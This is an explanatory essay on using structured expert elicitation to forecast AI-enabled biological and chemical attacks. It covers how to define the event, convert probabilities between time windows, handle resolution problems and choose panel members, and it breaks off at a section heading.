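# Structured expert elicitation for forecasting AI-enabled biological and chemical risk

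## What structured expert elicitation is and why rare attacks call for it

Structured expert elicitation (SEE) is a documented procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' probability judgements. Analysts use it when a decision depends on how likely an event is and there is too little data to calculate its frequency. Nuclear regulators have long used it to estimate the chance of reactor accidents. A small group of researchers now uses it to estimate the chance that someone will use artificial intelligence to carry out a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack.

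AI companies need to know how likely an attack is when they decide which safeguards a model must have before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But "could not rule out" is compatible with almost any probability, and safeguards have drawbacks, including blocking some legitimate research. The developers' own tests do not settle the matter either, because they measure what a model can do but not how much that changes the risk of an attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) imagines a study which finds that an AI system enables an extra tenth of science graduates to carry out a demanding laboratory procedure, and asks how much more likely this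 makes a major epidemic.

### Why past cases do not give a frequency

An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident by counting accidents and dividing by the number of drivers. But deliberate biological and chemical attacks, such as the 1995 release of sarin in the Tokyo subway and the 2001 anthrax letters, are few, and they differ so much in means, motive and scale that they hardly form a class. No such attack helped by AI has been publicly reported. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2026 that AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons was "not yet realised", although he gave it more weight than any other misuse of AI.

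A run of years without an attack is only weak evidence about how likely an attack is. If the probability of an attack is *p* in every year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over fifty years, that chance is about 95% if *p* is 0.1% and about 61% if *p* is 1%. Fifty years without an attack would therefore do little to show which of two experts was right if one estimated 0.1% and the other 1%. Rejecting the 1% estimate at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 300 years without an attack.

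That calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same, which is the point in dispute. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that AI-enabled weapons scenarios differ from earlier ones because AI has no precedent, and that first attempts to quantify them must therefore rely heavily on experts.

When there are too few accidents to learn from, engineers split a failure into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, its first large-scale use for catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. It works well when analysts can list the possible failures in advance and know how the components behave. Jackson and colleagues doubt that either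 condition holds for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings. Attacks are harder still to model because an attacker, unlike a faulty component, can study the defences and choose another route.

Experiments cannot fill the gap directly either. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study of AI assistance in weapons development could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers use harmless substitute tasks instead, and governments often classify what they know about real programmes.

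Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement. Righetti cites the risk scholars Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, who in 2009 called expert judgement on terrorism "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. He also describes a long dispute over whether terrorism analysis should use numbers at all. Many participants settle for a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which a qualitative account of the threat accompanies every figure. This seems the right way to read estimates in this field, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much of it rests on argument.

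### The vocabulary of a panel

The people who give their judgements in a study form its panel. Their answers are subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. A biologist who gives an event a 2% chance of happening within the year should find a bet on it exactly as attractive as a bet, for the same prize, on drawing a red ball from an urn with 2 red balls among 100.

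Experts can also show their uncertainty by giving a credible interval, a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability. Righetti's estimate of the current yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold range.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if they give 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should occur. This check shows almost nothing when events are rare. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a hundred events, the most likely result is that none occurs, but that would also happen more than a third of the time if the true probability were 1%. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that comparison with the past reveals little about predictions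 of rare events such as bioterrorism. Some organisers therefore test their experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

Baseline risk is the probability that a panel gives before it assumes any particular AI capability or safeguard, and uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. In a pilot study of cyberattacks by Murray and colleagues, the baseline was professional forecasters' estimate that a criminal group had a 25% chance of developing working malware without a language model. Cybersecurity experts then estimated a 30–35% chance with the models of the time, an uplift of five to ten percentage points. Baselines are not always comparable between studies. This one is for a group with no language model, while Righetti's is for a world where the present barriers to an attack are still in place.

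Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers invite for their strong records in past forecasting tournaments. The name comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded in the 2010s. For example, five superforecasters and six specialists gave estimates for Righetti's model.

### How elicitation differs from a survey or a single guess

Righetti reports that in a survey US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, experts put the likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Nobody can score that forecast without knowing what counts as an attack, including whether one poisoned letter would. SEE begins by defining the quantity precisely enough that two people who see the same facts would agree on whether the event has happened. Even careful organisers can fail to make a question clear.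 Murray and colleagues had to exclude two experts' answers after their workshop because later discussion confirmed that the two had misunderstood the question.

Each expert then gives a best estimate, states how uncertain they are, and writes down their reasons. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 5%, an organiser who has only the numbers can do little except average them. The reasons may show that the two disagree only about how many people would attempt an attack. A narrower question or some evidence on that point could then bring their estimates closer.

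Experts give their first answers independently, so that nobody adjusts to a senior colleague before forming a view. Lack of independence is a real weakness of ordinary expert review. For example, Righetti's eleven reviewers arrived at medians close to his own, but they were reviewing his report with his model and evidence to hand, which may explain some of the agreement. Their agreement therefore supports his estimates less than if they had reached similar medians independently.

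Finally, the organisers fix the rule for combining the answers before they see the answers, because choosing it afterwards would in effect let them choose the result. If four experts give 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is about 2.8%, their median is 0.55% and their geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is about 0.3%. All three are defensible, and the highest is about nine times the lowest.

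A single expert's guess lacks most of these protections, however knowledgeable the expert. Righetti points to two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar mathematical models and reached vastly different conclusions. Someone who consulted only one of them could not have seen how much the answer depended on which analyst they chose. SEE reveals such disagreement, but it cannot supply knowledge that no panel member has or correct a mistaken belief that all of them share.

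### Where the main protocols come from

Each of the best-known protocols was developed to fix a fault in earlier ways of consulting experts. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The method originated at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer first used it on a question about nuclear war. They wanted to avoid a problem with committee meetings, in which the most senior or most insistent person tends to sway the others.

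Anonymity doesn't show which experts estimate well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the Classical Model to weight experts by their scores on seed questions, rather than equally or by reputation. Analysts adopted it for nuclear safety and other technical risks. In the 2000s, the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) to replace undocumented, improvised interviews. It gives a facilitator templates and a set order of steps for leading a group to one agreed distribution.

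The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method. It was designed to avoid the pressure towards consensus and the expense of meeting in person. Murray and colleagues, who followed it in their pilot, say the discussion stage is for clearing up ambiguous wording, sharing evidence and encouraging critical thinking. The experts don't need to agree at the end because a formula combines their revised answers.

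### What AI-enabled misuse covers

Here, AI-enabled misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to help plan, make or use a biological or chemical weapon. The term excludes laboratory accidents and harms from an AI system acting without a human attacker. Two kinds of AI system are relevant. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, answer questions and guide users through tasks in ordinary language. Specialised biological design tools learn from biological data and, according to Steph Guerra in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text.

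A panel needs to know which kind of danger it is forecasting. The usual worry about language models is that they spread existing skills to more people, while design tools might raise the limit of what the most skilled can do. McCallum made the same distinction when he took questions after his speech, describing an unsophisticated actor who gains a capability and a pathogen that nobody has seen before. The two dangers are becoming harder to separate because AI agents can now operate specialised tools for users. Safeguards are also uneven, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found safeguards of any sort in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

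Official assessments of current capability agree fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) finds that models perform up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, and are up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Bengio and colleagues also find that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but they consider the effect on real-world risk substantially uncertain. They note that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical than to biological risk.

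Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, although the results leaned in their favour. This looks like good evidence that high test scores do not translate directly into practical success, but the models tested are now old. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 did so less. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute has reported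 from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model. A panel that meets today must therefore judge how far the result of a careful experiment still applies a year or more later.

### The order of the work

The organisers of an elicitation first define the event by specifying the attacker, the kind of weapon, the minimum harm and the deadline. They then recruit the panel, because the definition determines which expertise is relevant. Next they elicit estimates, usually in more than one round, score the experts if they have seed questions, and combine the answers using their chosen rule.

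Decision-makers can rarely tell from a single combined probability what an AI system contributes to the risk. To estimate that contribution, organisers can ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else is true, such as AI reaching a given capability. Or they can build a risk model, a formula that splits the risk into parameters, and have the panel estimate each one. Either way, they need to check the results against later events, even if these are only intermediate ones such as a test score or the outcome of a trial. Finally, they need to report the estimate with its definition, its spread and the reasons for it, so that a company or government can see what it is relying on.

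## Defining the event to be forecast

Before a panel can give a useful probability, its organisers have to decide how much harm counts, by what date, and whether accidents count as well as attacks. They also have to decide whether to ask about biological and chemical weapons together or separately, whether to include all attacks or only those that an AI system helped with, and who will judge whether AI helped. If they leave these choices open, each expert will make them privately, and two experts who agree about the world may give very different answers.

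Two large panels published results in mid-2026 that show how much a forecast depends on how the event is defined. Neither set out to study biological or chemical weapons alone, but a news report has already recast one of their figures as the chance that AI could kill millions.

### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

The first panel took part in a Delphi study by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 claimed expertise in the category that includes weapons.

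For each risk, every expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The catastrophic level started at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss. It also had descriptions for eight other kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy.

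The weapons category was called "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". The panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome in this category was 21.0% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.0%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might move with a different sample of experts, not how uncertain the experts were about the event.

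Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But a cyberattack that killed nobody and cost $100 billion would also count as catastrophic. Many of the experts seem to have had cyberattacks in mind. Saeri and colleagues published five representative comments on the category. Four are about cyberattacks, and the fifth mentions biological and chemical tools only in a list.

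One of those comments shows another ambiguity, which is whether the catastrophic level applies to total losses or to a single attack. The expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than the catastrophic level, which they put at 20 billion dollars a year. That figure is not on the severity scale, but it is 100 billion divided by five, so the expert was apparently adding up every loss over the whole period. By that count, the catastrophe is already happening. Another expert could reasonably have imagined one enormous attack, which might never happen.

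The scale also left out losses between 10 billion and 100 billion dollars. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level at 10 billion dollars, then raised it to 100 billion after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already caused more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. The level below still ended at 10 billion. They did not add a sixth level to fill the gap because they decided it would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise. At least one participant asked which level to choose for a loss in the gap.

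### One-tenth of humanity

The second panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer a new set of questions in each "wave". The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the panel and conducted Wave 9 between 19 May and 10 June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, over five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. That threshold is about 800 million deaths, 800 times the number in the MIT definition.

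The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. FRI describes the difference in risk between the two as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

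The same wave included a question about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts also estimated a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives a chance of roughly 16% that the event happens by 2031.

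LEAP's estimate is lower than the MIT panel's 21% under business as usual, even though LEAP's event should be easier to meet, since it could come from any use of AI and needs only 50 deaths, while the MIT estimate covers only catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks. The MIT experts may have counted losses that built up over several years, or harms that LEAP left out, such as damage to democracy. They may also have been more worried. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to treat either number as *the* probability of an AI catastrophe.

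Saeri and colleagues give a similar warning about forecasting tournaments such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They report tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, far below their own, but note that the tournament threshold was 800 million deaths.

### Converting between time windows

Forecasts for different periods are easier to compare once they are all yearly. With a constant yearly chance *q* and independent years, the chance *P* of at least one event in *n* years is

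*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and so *q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

The MIT panel's 12% over five years converts to a yearly chance of about 2.5%, because the fifth root of 0.88 is about 0.975. The 21% figure becomes about 4.6% a year. Dividing by five would give 2.4% and 4.2%, so this shortcut is fairly accurate for small probabilities and less accurate for larger ones.

A constant rate is hard to believe when AI systems are improving quickly. Yearly chances of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3.5% and 5.5% also compound to about 12% over five years. A company about to release a model needs the first-year figure, while a government planning its vaccine stocks needs the fifth-year figure, which is eleven times as high. Organisers who care about the difference should ask for a separate probability for each year.

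LEAP's answers show that experts do not always assume a constant rate. In the rapid scenario, the median answers imply a yearly chance of about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% for the rest of the century. The medians for different dates may come from different people, so these rates are only a rough guide to what any one expert believes.

Yearly figures can also make unlike events look comparable. In FRI's 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. The MIT panel's 2.5% is for a different event, so the gap between the figures does not mean that one panel was eight times as worried as the other, or that biology makes up about an eighth of the risk from AI-enabled weapons.

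Neither conclusion follows. An epidemic that escaped from a laboratory with no help from AI would count only in the 0.3%, and an expensive AI-assisted cyberattack would count only in the 2.5%. Since neither event contains the other, the ratio of the two figures has no useful meaning. One figure also comes from its panel's mean while the other is its panel's median, and a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot without moving the median.

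### Attacks, accidents and unexplained outbreaks

Saeri and colleagues tried to separate deliberate harm from other kinds. Their weapons category covers harm by people who use AI as a tool. A second category, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm that could come from misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing goals that nobody intended. It received almost the same probability as the weapons category, 21.5% under business as usual. But they acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Neither category therefore gives the probability of that event, and adding the two would count some attacks twice.

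LEAP's smaller event combines accidents and attacks. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation of AI by humans ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. A biosecurity official can therefore learn very little from the 62%, even though it includes the events they worry about.

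Investigators may not be able to tell a biological attack from an accident or a natural outbreak. Scientists and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began. Organisers therefore need to name a body that will decide, set a deadline for its decision, and say how the question resolves if it reaches no conclusion. They usually count an unexplained outbreak as "no", which means the panel is forecasting a *recognised* attack, and that is somewhat less likely than an attack of any kind.

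The definition needs a separate deadline for the harm, because an epidemic that starts in the last month of the forecast period may kill most of its victims after the period ends. If the threshold is a large number of deaths, such as 10% of humanity, the definition must also specify whether ordinary deaths count, since roughly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years anyway.

### Deciding whether AI made the difference

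"AI-enabled attack" could mean at least three things: any attack that happens in a world with advanced AI, an attack by someone who used an AI system, or an attack that would have failed or done less harm without an AI system.

Organisers can check the second meaning against evidence, such as an attacker's saved conversations with a chatbot. But it will become less informative as AI spreads. If nearly everyone uses AI for everyday work, nearly every attacker will have used it for something, perhaps only to translate a document. Some LEAP forecasters similarly argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks.

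This disagreement affects the numbers. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. Individual experts' estimates may differ partly because they assign causes differently, even when they expect the same events. FRI's summary leaves room for this because it refers to a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and an "AI-related" one in another. An attack by a terrorist who got advice from a chatbot would fit the second description better than the first.

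The third meaning is closest to what an AI company wants to know, but it depends on a world that nobody can observe. An expert in the MIT study raised this problem while discussing a different risk, that AI would work worse for some groups than for others. The expert asked whether harm meant "absolute harm" or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo", and gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so those patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. But if they would not have received the more expensive blood test anyway, it is unclear how many of the deaths to attribute to the formula.

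The same problem arises with weapons. Suppose someone who would have killed five people with a crude device instead kills five hundred with the help of an AI system. The attack would have happened without AI, but AI made it a hundred times as deadly. Panel members who have to answer yes or no to "did AI enable it?" will probably disagree, even if they all know all the facts.

Conditional forecasts avoid some of this difficulty. If organisers ask about attacks of every kind, with and without a given AI capability, nobody has to decide whether a particular attack was AI-enabled.

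### Why chemical risk needs a question of its own

Researchers and companies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. The MIT study used a broader category that also included high-yield explosives, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Saeri and colleagues accept that broad categories may hide important distinctions, but say that finer ones would have overburdened experts, who already had 24 risks to rate.

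Neither their study nor LEAP Wave 9 gives a probability for chemical weapons. FRI's 2025 study and Righetti's model are about epidemics, and the pilot by Murray and colleagues was about cyberattacks. None of these studies separately estimates the risk of an AI-enabled chemical attack, so that risk is best treated as unmeasured rather than small.

A pooled figure can't replace separate biological and chemical estimates, because raising the harm threshold changes the two probabilities differently. An infection can spread between people, while a chemical harms only the people it reaches. It is therefore hard to see how a chemical attack could kill a million people, let alone a tenth of humanity. The best-known chemical attack, the Tokyo sarin attack, killed fewer than the 50 people that LEAP required for its smaller event. At a high threshold, a "CBRN" estimate contains almost no information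 about chemical weapons, however likely a chemical attack may be.

At a low threshold the problem can be reversed. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 50 people were 0.2% for biological weapons and 1% for chemical ones (both numbers are invented), the combined chance would be about 1.2%. If a new AI model then doubled the biological risk, the combined figure would rise to only about 1.4%, and a reader could easily dismiss the change as noise. Neither total would help a company decide whether to restrict answers about biology, chemistry or both.

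Pooling also makes it unclear whose knowledge the estimate reflects. The 84 people who rated the MIT weapons category had declared expertise in the category as a whole, so an expert on computer security could qualify without knowing anything about toxic chemicals. The published comments suggest that many raters were thinking about computers.

### Questions that nobody can resolve

A forecasting question "resolves" when someone can establish the answer and score the forecasts. A strict rule makes this possible but can exclude events that seem to fit. In Wave 9, for example, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. FRI decided that this didn't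 count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Many people would say that a government had restricted an AI model, but the rule made clear why the answer was still no.

For some questions, no such rule seems possible. No test will show whether an attack would have failed without AI, or whether AI progress up to 2030 was "rapid". Organisers can instead ask forecasters what share of a panel will later agree with such a claim, then check the forecasts by holding a vote. This approach is known as intersubjective resolution.

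In an early LEAP wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI originally reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the predicted share of panellists choosing a scenario differs from the probability of that scenario.

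Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that most panellists would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. This is well above her own probability of rapid progress, although she has made no mistake.

LEAP's actual question was even further from a probability, because it was about vote share rather than the winner. If the expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% to do so otherwise, her average expected share is again 36%. That is her best answer under squared-error scoring, which LEAP used. Under absolute-error scoring, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. titotal points out that hardly anyone filling in a long survey will work this out. The question and its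 scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it.

FRI corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of FRI defended the method, arguing that it separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what the rest of the group will say, and that researchers can reward accuracy. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. Titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the whole report, but thought it mattered for this question because nobody can now tell what the respondents thought they were being asked.

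I find titotal's criticism more persuasive for weapons forecasts, where the same ambiguity could be serious.

Suppose a panel had to predict what share of its members will later agree that AI enabled a mass-casualty attack. One expert is certain that an attack will happen and expects 40% of the panel to say AI enabled it. Another thinks there is a 40% chance of an attack and is certain that, if it happens, the whole panel will say AI enabled it. Both would answer 40%, even though they disagree about how likely an attack is.

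Titotal's remedy is to split the question. Organisers would first ask for the expert's own probability of each scenario, which they can't score. They would then ask how likely each scenario is to win the panel's vote, and what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. They can score these answers.

### A question and its repair

A poorly worded question might be: "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophic CBRN attack in the next five years?" It leaves "cause" and "catastrophic" undefined, pools four kinds of weapon, and names nobody to decide the answer. A repaired version could begin like this:

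> What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, a person or group not acting for a government deliberately releases a biological agent that kills at least 50 people within twelve months of its release? The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2034, the World Health Organization or the government of an affected country has publicly concluded that the release was deliberate and that at least 50 people died. Otherwise the answer is no.

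The organisers would then repeat the question with "chemical" in place of "biological", and repeat both with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. The lower threshold counts chemical attacks that kill too few people to meet the higher one, and the higher threshold shows how much of the biological risk comes from large epidemics.

A follow-up question would ask, "If such an attack happens, what is the probability that a court or official inquiry finds, by the same date, that the attacker used an AI system to plan it or to make the weapon?" Multiplying the two answers gives the probability of an attack with documented AI use. Experts could also estimate the probability that such an attack would have failed without AI. Nobody can score that estimate, so the organisers should report it separately, with the experts' reasons.

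Even the repaired question misses some of the risk. It excludes attacks by governments, and it counts an attack as "no" if the authorities never recognise it or keep their findings secret. A panel could give a low probability because it expects few attacks or because it expects poor investigations, so the organisers should ask which.

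## Choosing the panel

A question about a biological attack that kills at least 50 people may be short, but no single profession can answer it. A panel needs at least five kinds of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | What it helps the panel judge |
|---|---|
| Laboratory biology or chemistry | How many people could do the technical work, and how often they would fail |
| Past weapons programmes | Where earlier governments and groups got stuck, even with money and time |
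| Terrorism and intent | How many people want to kill on this scale, and why they choose one weapon over another |
| Public-health response | How many people would die before doctors contained the harm, and whether investigators would recognise an attack |
| AI capability | What AI systems can do now, what they may do by the deadline, and who will have access to them |

Hardly anyone has all five, because each takes years to acquire, governments keep some of the history secret, and knowledge of AI goes out of date within months. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper said that specialists in fields such as biology are scarce and that those who also understand AI development are scarcer still, but that meaningful estimates require people with both kinds of expertise. Jackson and colleagues expect a practical understanding of AI to spread, but for now organisers have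 to bring together people who each have part of the knowledge.

Experts with the same kind of knowledge can also give very different estimates. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two biosecurity experts' estimates of how many people in American universities have the skills and facilities to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70, at least 85 times fewer. They disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and how closely laboratories watch their staff.

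Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) argue in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that a good judge must know the subject, be able to adapt that knowledge to new circumstances, and be able to express it in numbers. The last two abilities matter a great deal for forecasting AI-enabled attacks, which nobody has seen, but a list of publications doesn't show whether an expert has them.

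### Credentials and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the experts most respected by their peers are also the most accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from medicine, epidemiology, ecology and other life sciences. After short introductions, participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions in their field, discussed them and answered again.

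The participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. The correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and it was high even in workshops where most people were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. People with more years of experience also got higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and the correlation between the two was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after the discussion.

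Status may still have a weak relationship with accuracy. In nine of the twelve correlations, higher-status people tended to be more accurate. Weighted by the number of participants, the correlations average about 0.18 in that direction in both rounds, so status would explain roughly 3% of the differences in accuracy (0.18² ≈ 0.03). An advantage that small could easily go undetected in workshops with 13 to 25 people. Still, an organiser who picks a panel by reputation gains very little accuracy, and the group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as its most respected member.

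Hemming and colleagues found much the same when 76 people forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a harmful starfish. Accuracy had no clear relationship with age, academic title, employer, years of experience or how highly people rated their own knowledge. Other participants had not recommended the most accurate forecasters.

Hemming and colleagues compared many characteristics of participants and found one clear difference, between men and women. The typical woman's 80% credible intervals contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the typical man, yet participants were twice as likely to recommend men as experts. With so many comparisons, one difference could be chance, and the researchers did not know what share of the field was male. But the finding is a good reason not to rely on recommendations alone.

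Specialists may be too hopeful about their own subject. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers predicted whether experiments would give the same result when repeated. They put the chance of this at 75% or higher in 63% of forecasts within their speciality and 51% of those outside it. They were also slightly less accurate within their speciality, although that difference may be due to chance. A panel on biological weapons could have the same problem if its biologists overestimate how often a difficult procedure works.

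Skill with numbers looks more promising for choosing panelists. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between participants' accuracy and their education, publications or experience, but it found moderate correlations between accuracy and both numeracy test scores and self-reported expertise in statistics. More accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise. These analyses were exploratory, so they suggest that a numeracy test could be an easy way to screen panelists but don't prove that it works.

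The best guide to choosing experts is their past performance on similar questions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, says a US intelligence forecasting tournament confirmed this. Nobody has such a record on mass-casualty attacks. Organisers can score people on related questions that resolve sooner, but they can't be sure that someone who predicts laboratory results well will also predict terrorism well.

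All these studies used questions whose answers eventually became known, and most participants had some relevant training. The results support defining expertise broadly among people who understand the question. They don't show that a random member of the public would do as well, and Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally beat laypeople on facts within their field.

### How many people to recruit

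Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, review the research on panel size and conclude that five to twelve people are enough for a fairly stable average. One extreme answer can move the result a lot in a panel of fewer than five, and each extra person beyond twelve adds very little. Most practical guidance recommends four to ten people, plus a few more in case some drop out.

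The Great Barrier Reef study fits this advice. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided participants into eight groups, and groups of five to nine did about as well on average as all 58 people who finished. Almost a quarter of the original 76 had withdrawn, so they recommend recruiting ten to twelve people.

Small panels do well because experts share many of the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* experts have errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*. Averaging their answers then reduces the error as much as averaging

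*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

fully independent experts. If *ρ* is 0.3 (an invented figure), five experts are worth 2.3 independent ones, twelve are worth 2.8 and 58 are worth 3.2. No number of experts would be worth more than 3.4. But if more varied recruitment reduced *ρ* to 0.1, twelve experts would be worth 5.7. Organisers therefore gain more from finding people who make different mistakes than from finding more people.

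Anca Hanea, who helped develop the IDEA protocol, said in an interview for ISRM's *Structured Expert Judgment* that organisers want diverse experts but "do not know exactly what that means". She said they therefore look for differences in world view, gender, age and experience. For AI-enabled weapons, world view may matter most, because people's general attitudes to AI and terrorism could affect all their answers.

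A panel of ten also has only two people for each of the five kinds of knowledge. If one of its two terrorism researchers withdraws, nobody can challenge the other's estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. Larger panels make more sense when organisers want to compare groups of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

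A larger panel usually examines each question in less depth. The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues could show how opinion varies across a field, but nobody could question each of them for an hour about one number. A panel of eight can spend two days reading the same evidence and finding out why they disagree. A government setting a safety rule would probably learn more from the panel of eight, because it has to judge whether the experts' reasons are good. If there are too many questions for one group, Hemming and Burgman's guide recommends recruiting more people and dividing the questions between several groups.

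### Invitations, payment, interests and secrets

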